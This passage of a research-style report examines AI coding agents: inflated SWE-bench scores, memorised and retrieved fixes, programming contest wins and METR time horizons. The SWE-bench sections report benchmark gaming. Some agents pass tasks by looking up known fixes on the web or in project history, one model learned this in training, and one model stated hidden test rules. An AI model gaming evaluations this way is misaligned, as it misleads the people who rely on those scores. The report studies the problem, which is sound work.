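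A shortage of computing power is a reason to expect the quality gap to close later. Still, a lab that could only double its research speed would reach any given improvement in half the time, and improvements to scaffolds may need little computing power.

### Intentions that stay with people

Narayanan and Kapoor compare software work to a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, then design and write the code, then deliver a result they have checked and can answer for. They argue that AI has made the middle much faster but left the two ends mostly unchanged. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which AI agents increased lines written eightfold but releases by only 30%.

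Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a review of earlier research in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would make developers at the low end only 1.1 times as productive and those at the high end about 2.6 times. A 30% gain is roughly what one would expect if coding took a quarter of developers' time and agents did it eight times as fast. This comparison is rough because agents may use more lines to do the same job and a release can contain any amount of work.

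The argument about deciding what software should do goes back 40 years to Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*. He separated accidental complexity, which comes from clumsy languages and tools, from essential complexity, which comes from the difficulty of specifying what the software should do. Better tools can remove only the first kind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over more decisions, but they think people will then move on to harder ones. Their reasons are that software keeps getting more complex and that companies gain no advantage from decisions anyone can delegate.

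A company's unstated plans can make good code unacceptable. Suppose a company plans to drop one of its two payment providers next month, but only three managers know. An agent asked to fix a bug might write a clean, well-tested patch that ties the program more closely to the provider being dropped. Neither the repository nor the tests would show anything wrong, but a reviewer who knew the plan would reject the patch. A human engineer could make the same mistake, but one who had worked there for years might have heard about the plan or known whom to ask.

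Companies could reduce this problem by giving agents access to their documents, messages and meeting notes, and training them to ask better questions. That would help only when somebody already knows the answer. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals can change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good. An agent can't look up a preference that nobody has formed yet, though it could help people form one by quickly building three versions for them to try.

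Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about delivery has less to do with the quality gap. They think people should remain accountable for important software, and that laws and professional norms can keep them accountable even if the technical obstacles disappear. That could preserve many engineering jobs, since a company might require human approval even for code as good as anything its engineers could write. Their essay is mainly about employment, and its conclusion could be right even if the quality gap closed completely.

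### How earlier doubts have fared

Sceptics have often been wrong about AI. Lambert says coding assistants have disproved many earlier claims about what it takes to build large models, and Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress and that he could be making the same mistake. Horthy also accepts that future models may solve the maintenance problem. The predictions that Todd scored show how quickly a benchmark can go from very hard to nearly solved.

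Predictions of rapid automation have also failed. During Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many researchers hoped that a field called AutoML would automate the design of neural networks, but it never changed his job. Narayanan and Kapoor recall similar hopes that the early programming languages FORTRAN and COBOL would let ordinary people write their own software. These examples are limited evidence, because none of those tools could attempt a whole programming task as today's agents can.

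Some of the newest evidence for acceleration is hard for outsiders to assess. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on Anthropic's research speed and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic said the details might help competitors. Salvaggio also notes that the report appeared shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The redactions leave other researchers with less to check, though they don't show that METR was wrong.

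### Where the two sides disagree

The answers to these questions would do most to settle the dispute:

1. Do higher scores on SWE-bench mean that agents write better code, or mainly that they pass more tests?
2. Does skill in programming contests carry over to ordinary software engineering?
3. How long a task can agents finish alone, and does the answer change when the goal is unclear?
4. Would experienced reviewers accept agents' work as often as they accept work by skilled people?
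5. Does code stay easy to change after agents have worked on it for months, and do the teams that use it get more done?
6. When agents rewrite their own scaffolds, do they improve at work they weren't practising on?
7. Can training teach qualities that no test checks?
8. Is AI speeding up AI research, and will a shortage of computing power or human judgement limit the speedup?

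## What rising SWE-bench scores measure

When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of its tasks. In September 2026, the best agent solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents have become much better at fixing small, well-described bugs, but part of the rise in scores comes from faulty tests and from models having already seen the solutions.

### From 2% to 97%

Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a tracker of record scores, credits the 1.96% to Anthropic's Claude 2, which worked without an agent scaffold. Claude 2 was tested on the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, many of which were unclear or unfairly graded. OpenAI then hired software developers, 93 according to *UTBoost* (2025), to find sound tasks. Three people reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. So some of the rise since 2023 came from giving models tools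 and removing bad tasks.

Vals AI no longer runs new models on SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark is saturated. Progress seemed to be levelling off by February 2026, when the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But by June Claude Mythos had 93.9% on Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. In September Claude Opus 5 was first in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking with 97.0%, and nine other systems scored 92% or more.

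Leaderboards often mix scaffolds, which can exaggerate progress in the models. When Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page moved to a better scaffold, new environments and higher token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly with no change to the models. Vals AI avoids most of this problem by running nearly every model in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. In that scaffold, GPT-5 solved 69.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, solved 96.2%. The gain was largest on the 42 tasks that reviewers thought would take an engineer one to four hours, where GPT-5 solved 26% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98%.

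Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small bug fixes. Brand and Denain report that reviewers expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. The human-written fixes changed an average of five lines in the first group and 14 in the second. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, and nearly half of all the tasks come from Django. The time estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks for METR took between 8 and 84 minutes.

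### OpenAI's two audits

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures on Verified were the fault of the models or of the tasks. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one independently. Another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required particular implementation details, as with pylint's `get_annotation`. In 26, they checked for behaviour that the description left out, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

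The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is still more than Brand and Denain's 2025 estimate of 5–10%, based on a manual check of 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed. Both studies looked for faults mainly among failures, a method better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because agents pass the lenient ones.

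OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Yu and colleagues report an average fix of 107 lines across four files. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited Pro and published the results on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task inside its repository, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of roughly 30%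 and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

This time OpenAI also looked for lenient tests. They were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Lenient tests may be more common than that. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a check of 100 random Pro tasks in which leniency was the most common problem with the tests. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

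The same post describes a test that only an incorrect program can pass. The task, from a Go project called flipt, includes an operator that should return true when a value is missing from a list. The test gives it the value 3 and the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]`, and passes only if the operator returns false. The project's developers made this mistake in the original code and later fixed it, but the benchmark kept the old test.

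### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Verified, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. If all 82 had been impossible, no agent could have scored above 83.6%. The earlier apparent plateau at 80.9% fit that ceiling quite well.

Something similar happened on Pro. The engineers found faults that should stop a correct solution from passing in 24.7% of the tasks, not counting those whose main fault was a lenient test. That implies a maximum score of about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%.

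Agents may be able to pass many flawed tasks honestly. OpenAI called the flawed Verified tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some occasionally. An agent might guess a function's name from the surrounding code, or notice two related bugs and fix them too.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a later repair of Pro, gives some idea of how often agents get past an unstated requirement. It describes 27 tasks with corrected instructions. Before the correction, every system tested, including Claude Opus 5, failed 18 of the 27. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test expected the name `Sample` where a natural reading of the instructions gave `Sample.app`. Once the instructions mentioned removing `.app`, all five systems shown solved the task. So good agents sometimes get past an unstated requirement, but they fail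 more often. Since Claude Opus 5 passed at least four-fifths of the flawed tasks in Verified, it probably had some other help there. The comparison is rough because the two sets of faults may not be equally hard to get around.

Lenient tests can raise an agent's score on some tasks, though they can't explain how it passes others whose tests are too strict. To measure this effect, Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for Verified. They found the lines of code that each fix affected and added tests that ran them. Then they had a language model write wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. They also loosened tests that rejected valid alternatives. The new tests rejected about one in five of the top 30 agents' previously passing patches (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

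Language models wrote these tests and voted on which patches were equivalent to the human fix, so some of the rejected patches may be correct. The measured inflation also depends on how thoroughly researchers test the patches. The earlier *UTBoost* strengthened the tests for only ten of the 500 tasks and lowered the same agent's score by one point.

### What the models remember

An agent can also pass an unfair test from memory, as with Django's `edit_only` parameter. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If the model solved all 31 from memory, that added about six points to its score.

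To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about every Verified task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the human fix, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced fixes or exact details from some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced a Django issue about usernames and the corrected line of code. Claude repeated a programmer's comment word for word. These examples show that the models had been trained on the material, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce.

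Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often models recall benchmark tasks. They revealed each issue to a model a little at a time, without showing it the code, and human experts looked for details in its answers that it could not have got from the prompt. Every model they tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

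A model that recalls a fix may not need that memory to solve the task, so *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much memory affects scores. It treats a fix as probably part of a model's training data if the project still contained that fix at the model's training cutoff. With those tasks removed from Verified, the scores of the top ten submissions fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On tasks of one to four hours, they fell by more than 20%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because developers later rewrote or deleted the fix in most of the remaining tasks, and those tasks could be harder.

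Wu and colleagues also found that the effect shrank from 42.5% for a model released in 2023 to 5.2% for one released in 2025. If memory were causing the rise in scores, newer models should have lost more when the familiar tasks were removed.

Researchers disagree about whether it counts as cheating when a model uses a solution given in the issue it is asked to fix. An earlier study cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) found that the issue text or comments gave away the solution for 32.67% of successful patches. Brand and Denain don't see this as a flaw in the benchmark, because people who report bugs to real projects often suggest a fix.

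Agents can also look up the answer during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on Pro came from retrieving the known fix, usually from the web. When Cursor, the code editor company that employs Jain, restricted internet access and hid the project history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The agent could therefore solve many of the problems without retrieving the fix, though perhaps partly from memory. The score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by less than a point.

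Training can reward this habit. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin for the AI company Poolside, describes a model in training whose score on Pro jumped by 20% in a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. The score jumped because the model had found the fixes in the project history.

### Fresh and altered tasks

Changing a benchmark's surface while keeping its problems the same is a more direct way to test for familiarity. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues in Verified and renamed files and functions, so Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code near each bug. For these two changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

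*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, for a different comparison. DeepSWE consists of 113 original tasks with no published solutions for an agent to find (Shi, 2026). The paper compares scores on 89 of these tasks with scores on MaxxBench, a version in which other researchers slightly changed the requirements or the starting code.

| Model | Tasks | Original score | Altered score | Fall in points |
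|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 300 Verified tasks with the clearest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89 DeepSWE tasks | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
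| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 89 DeepSWE tasks | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |

On Verified, renaming caused most of the drop in performance. The agents spent most of the extra effort navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the altered one, but submitted the same patch both times. Familiarity with a repository can therefore save an agent a long search even when it could work out the fix without that familiarity.

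The result on newer tasks suggests that the changes didn't simply make the work harder. But this evidence is weak, because GPT-5.4 mini solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also tested models well below the frontier and ran them with default settings. GPT-5.1 scored 69.8% on the original tasks when Vals AI ran it in the same scaffold, compared with 44.6% in their study. DeepSeek V4 Flash explored the repositories most thoroughly and lost the fewest points, so stronger agents with more time might lose less.

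The score drops on DeepSWE are harder to interpret, because MaxxBench changes what the agent has to do. Scores might fall because the new requirements are a little harder than the original ones, or because developers trained their models on tasks very similar to the originals. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls such training "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from contamination, which it calls "benchleaking".

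It also found signs of leaked test material in Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The hidden tests require each voice to stay within a range of notes that the instructions never mention. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. It also stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. This doesn't contradict the decline that Wu and colleagues saw up to 2025, but the decline may not hold for every developer.

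### How much of the gain is real

No study has applied all these corrections to the best current agents, but we can make a deliberately harsh estimate for Claude Opus 5, which scores 97% on Verified. If stronger tests rejected the same share of its patches as they did for the agents Yu and colleagues examined, its score would fall to about 78%. Subtracting another 14.4 points, the largest fall Chen and colleagues measured, leaves about 63%. The true figure is probably higher, because the two corrections overlap and newer agents may write fewer incomplete fixes.

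The same corrections would lower GPT-5's score from 69% to about 41%. The gap between the two models would shrink from 28 points to 22, so most of the gain would remain. The whole gain would disappear only if newer models relied on memory, lookups and lenient tests much more than older ones do. Some newer models do look up more answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain on small, clearly described bugs.

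The gain is much weaker evidence about the quality gap, since even perfect tests of behaviour would accept the split `LOG_WARNING()` message. METR's maintainer reviews avoid this limit, but researchers often score self-modifying agents on SWE-bench, where it still applies.

### The successors

The repaired version of Pro is already close to saturation. Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. They kept an edited instruction only if an engineer who had never seen the original could use the new text alone to write a solution that passed the hidden tests. They also blocked network access during runs and graded each patch in a clean copy of the repository. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%), and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%.

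Scores could rise even though cheating became harder, because many of the old faults had penalised correct work. In 44 runs, for instance, the old grader couldn't install its hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed. But scores could still be inflated after the repair. The original fixes for the tasks are older than the models, so the models may have memorised them. The engineers also discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests instead of writing better tests, and similar weaknesses may remain in the tasks they kept.

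Dan and colleagues selected 51 harder tasks on which scores still range from 52.9% to 98.0%. The tasks separate weaker systems from one another well, but not the top four. The choice of scaffold now seems to matter less for some models. Across three scaffolds, the full-set score varied by less than two points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for Inkling, a weaker model. Earlier in 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found a difference of almost 15 points between two scaffolds for the smallest version of GPT-5.4.

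Some developers have moved to private tasks. Cursor takes many of the tasks in its benchmark, CursorBench, from its internal code and replaces them every few months. This makes contamination less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the grading. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* index no longer includes any version of SWE-bench. It combines Terminal-Bench, a set of questions about codebases, and FrontierCode 2.0, which tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code.

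## What wins in programming contests show

In 2022, the strongest AI system did about as well as an average competitor on Codeforces, a programming contest website. By August 2026, AI systems had outscored every human at three of the leading contests. These wins are strong evidence that models can solve hard, precisely stated problems, but contests don't test most of what reviewers look for in a pull request.

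### How a contest problem works

A contest problem fully specifies the input the program will receive, the input's maximum size, the required output, and the time and memory limits. Contestants write a short program from scratch and submit it to an automatic judge, which quickly runs it on hidden tests. The score doesn't depend on how the code is written, and nobody needs the program after the contest.

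One problem at the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) involved a network of ducts carrying liquid to reservoirs. Each duct could be open, closed or partly open, and the program had to find the settings that filled all the reservoirs fastest. No university team solved it, but Google's Gemini did within half an hour. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Gemini gave each reservoir a priority. For any given priorities, a standard technique finds the best duct settings. A theorem then let Gemini solve the original problem by searching for the priorities that restricted the flow most. The hard part is finding that idea, and the program that follows from it can be fairly short.

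ICPC teams of three share one computer for five hours and get credit for a problem only if their program passes every test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, gives partial credit. Each of its six problems is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, some of which have smaller inputs and so allow slower programs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

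### Many candidates, few submissions

AI developers exploit these rules by generating far more programs than they submit. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how its o1-ioi system did this at the 2024 IOI:

1. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. It wrote other programs to generate random test inputs and to check that those inputs obeyed the problem's limits.
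3. It ran the candidates on the inputs and grouped together those that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups, using a learned quality score and penalties for failed tests, and submitted the best candidates from the top groups.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The system had therefore written gold-medal solutions during the contest but failed to select them. Submitting thousands of solutions is practical only with an automatic judge, since no maintainer will review 10,000 pull requests for one bug.

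Later models do more of the checking themselves. OpenAI's o3 often wrote a slow but simple solution, then compared its output with a faster program's to catch mistakes. Tested on the same IOI problems after the contest, it scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from about 1,000 candidates by a simple rule.

Extra attempts still make a big difference. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes Ultra-CC, a model NVIDIA trained for contests. With one attempt at each problem from the 2025 IOI, it averaged 304 points, below the gold threshold of 438. With five rounds of ten submissions, using the judge's scores to guide each new round, it averaged 502. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a single attempt at medium reasoning effort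 and scored below the average IOI contestant on every task but one.

### From average to first place

DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at roughly the level of the median Codeforces competitor, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). OpenAI's models then improved quickly, from a rating of 808 (11th percentile) for GPT-4o to 2,724 (99.8th percentile) for o3 in simulated Codeforces contests. At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, an OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants.

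The table gives the attempts, computing power and human help for some of the main results, where they are known.

| Contest | System | Result | Attempts | Computing and human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, 2022 | AlphaCode | About the median competitor | Up to a million candidates and 10 submissions per problem | People designed the selection procedure |
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI's o1-ioi | 213 of 600 points | 10,000 candidates per subtask, up to 50 submissions per problem | People designed the selection procedure |
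| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 20 submissions in total | Several models, able to run code but not use the internet |
| ICPC 2025 | Gemini | 10 of 12 problems | 17 submissions in total | Several agents that ran code and built on each other's attempts |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems | Several on the hardest problems | One model in a small scaffold, without internet access |
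| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA's Ultra-CC | 535 of 600 points | Up to 1,800 candidates and 50 submissions per problem | Up to 760 GPUs; people designed the selection procedure |

At the 2025 ICPC finals, the best human team solved 11 problems. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company hadn't trained any model specifically for the contest, and that its system solved 11 of the 12 problems on the first submission. The last problem took nine submissions, so mass submission can't explain the result, although the system may have generated many candidates internally.

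The AI systems and the student teams didn't compete under identical conditions. A commenter on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings quotes a statement that OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Gemini competed remotely, and Lin and Cheng note that ICPC confirmed its solutions but didn't validate the system that produced them. No newer result is available for comparison because ICPC now lists its 2026 finals for April 2027.

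The strongest results so far come from the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, which OpenAI sponsored. In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The system was stuck for hours on two of the five problems, and no human solved two of the five. An OpenAI researcher said that the company couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

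Ultra-CC then outscored every contestant at the 2026 IOI in August. Xu Qiwen had the highest score among them, 498. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) puts the number of contestants at nearly 400. NVIDIA ran the system during the contest under the same time and submission limits, but unofficially and without IOI supervision. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources weren't equal. If all 760 GPUs had run for the full ten hours, they would have used 7,600 GPU-hours.

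### Contests without a right answer

AtCoder also holds heuristic contests, in which the best possible answer would take too long to compute. Contestants might plan routes for a fleet of vehicles, for example, and score more for shorter routes. They can keep improving a program for hours without knowing how much better it could get. This is closer to some engineering work, such as making a slow system faster.

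In May 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI placed 21st among 1,000 people in one of these contests, as the company reports in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Later that year, an OpenAI model worked alone for ten hours in the AtCoder heuristic final and came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* puts his winning margin at about 9.5%. A Sakana AI agent that used several companies' models then won a four-hour contest against 804 people, and found a better method than the one the organisers had in mind.

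The organisers of the 2026 heuristic final chose a problem they thought would favour humans, but OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Reasoning models can therefore do more than find the single answer that a problem setter has prepared. But OpenAI's system had an exact score to improve, and nobody has such a score for maintainability.

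### How maintenance differs

| Feature | Contest problem | Maintenance task |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A complete statement with known limits | An issue that may leave out conventions, plans and unusual inputs |
| Starting point | An empty file | Code that other people wrote and still use |
| Feedback | An automatic verdict or score | Automatic tests, then comments from a reviewer |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A little computing, and sometimes a time penalty | A reviewer's time, or a fault in a working product |
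| Extra code | Harmless if the program is fast enough | More for people to read and maintain |
| Effect on other features | None | A fix can break something elsewhere |
| After acceptance | Nobody needs the program again | Other developers may change it for years |

Lin and Cheng argue that ICPC problems require the same skills as much engineering work: understanding a complex problem, planning a multi-step solution and implementing it without mistakes. That is plausible for work such as writing a scheduler or speeding up a database query. The way o3 checks its programs is also useful in engineering. An engineer who rewrites a slow function can run the old and new versions on thousands of inputs and compare the outputs.

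But the procedure o1-ioi used to choose programs would not help with the `LOG_WARNING()` patch. Both versions print the same text, so the procedure would group them together. A contestant also has no reason to reuse a project's existing helper function or keep a change small, because there is no project and any program that passes gets full marks.

Contest statements also specify details that engineers have to notice for themselves. A contest version of Django's password task would have specified whether a password could be a number, but in the real project the agent had to consider that possibility itself.

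### Do better contestants make better engineers?

OpenAI compared some of the same models on programming contests and repository work. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, the Codeforces rating rose by 450 points and the SWE-bench Verified score by 8.1 percentage points. From o1-preview to o1, the gains were 415 and 8.6, and from o1 to o3 they were 1,051 and 22.8. At each step, the SWE-bench Verified score rose by roughly one percentage point for every 50 points of Codeforces rating.

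The relationship was less regular on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects that involve building features across several files. The share of projects completed on the first attempt rose by ten percentage points from GPT-4o to o1-preview but by only three from o1-preview to o1, although the rating gains were similar.

OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps with real software tasks as well as contests. Its results support that, but they cover only four models from one company, and the later models differed in more than their contest skill. A repository score for o1-ioi, which had extra training on programming problems, would have better isolated the effect of contest practice, but OpenAI didn't report one. Both repository benchmarks also rely on automatic tests, so even a perfect correlation between contest and repository scores wouldn't show that models that do better in contests write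 code that maintainers prefer.

Training a model specifically for contests can make its scores a poor guide to its general ability. Ficek and colleagues trained a small model, Nano-CC, on contest problems and worked solutions from a stronger model. Its score on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6% to 71.6%, nearly matching the 72.6% of NVIDIA's general-purpose Ultra model, which has about 18 times as many parameters. The small model probably did not catch up as much at maintaining software, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply outside contests.

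*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) argues that a benchmark score shows broad engineering ability only if the tasks and grading cover that ability. It also calls for evidence on what the scores predict. The paper is about repository benchmarks, but its argument applies even more strongly to contests, which don't include a repository.

Poor contest results don't show that a model is a poor engineer either. GPT-5.5's single attempts at IOI problems mostly scored below the contestants' average, but few bug fixes require a new algorithm. An agent that can't solve the duct problem might still fix a small bug well, especially if it reads the surrounding code carefully.

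A rejected pull request doesn't show that a model can't reason. The contest results make it less likely that weak reasoning is the main cause of the quality gap on small, precisely described changes. Unstated requirements and unmeasured qualities are more likely causes. This supports the view that the gap could close quickly, because models may be able to meet many of those requirements once those are stated. But if engineers have to describe every change as precisely as a contest problem, they will still do much of the difficult work themselves.

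NVIDIA plans to release the version of Ultra-CC that competed at the 2026 IOI. Researchers could then give the same maintenance tasks to that version and to the general-purpose model it came from, and ask reviewers to judge the patches without knowing which model wrote them. If the contest model's patches were no better, that would be good evidence that contest training alone does little to close the quality gap.

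## How long a task agents can finish alone

Programming contests last hours and are won with short programs, but many software projects take weeks, and their engineers have to follow a plan, notice when it is failing and live with their earlier decisions. METR tracks how close agents are to finishing such work alone. It estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the agent is predicted to have a given chance of completing it, usually 50%. Horizons on software tasks grew from a few minutes in early 2023 to about 12 hours in February 2026. Agents can now do most of METR's original tasks, so the estimates for the longest horizons are the least certain.

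### From human times to a horizon

METR describes its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can grade. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR counts the task as two hours long. Each agent attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

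Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in hours, and METR adjusts a and b to fit the results. The chance is 50% when a − b log₂ t equals zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) hours.

Suppose an imaginary agent gets these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
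| 15 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each time the task gets four times as long, the odds of success fall to a third of what they were. The best fit has a = 1.10 and b = 0.55, which gives a horizon of 2² = 4 hours, even though none of the tasks takes four hours. On the same curve, the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that take about 42 minutes and 99% of tasks that take about 44 seconds. An agent with a four-hour horizon may therefore be dependable only on very small jobs.

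METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, but the two aren't independent. Both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, which can't fit success rates on easy and hard tasks separately. As METR (2026) points out, an agent that improves on hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

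A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work for four hours without help. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with this horizon might finish a task that takes a person four hours in under an hour. Likewise, an agent that runs all night hasn't shown that it can do a night's worth of human work. An agent also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

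The 50% is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of finishing each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have helped with only some of the failures, but an engineer who learned which tasks suited the agent could have relied on it more than the 50% suggests.

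"Human time" is how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An engineer who already knows the code would probably be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

### The trend

In METR's original data, from 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of this table come from that revision, and the last comes from Cotra.

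| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

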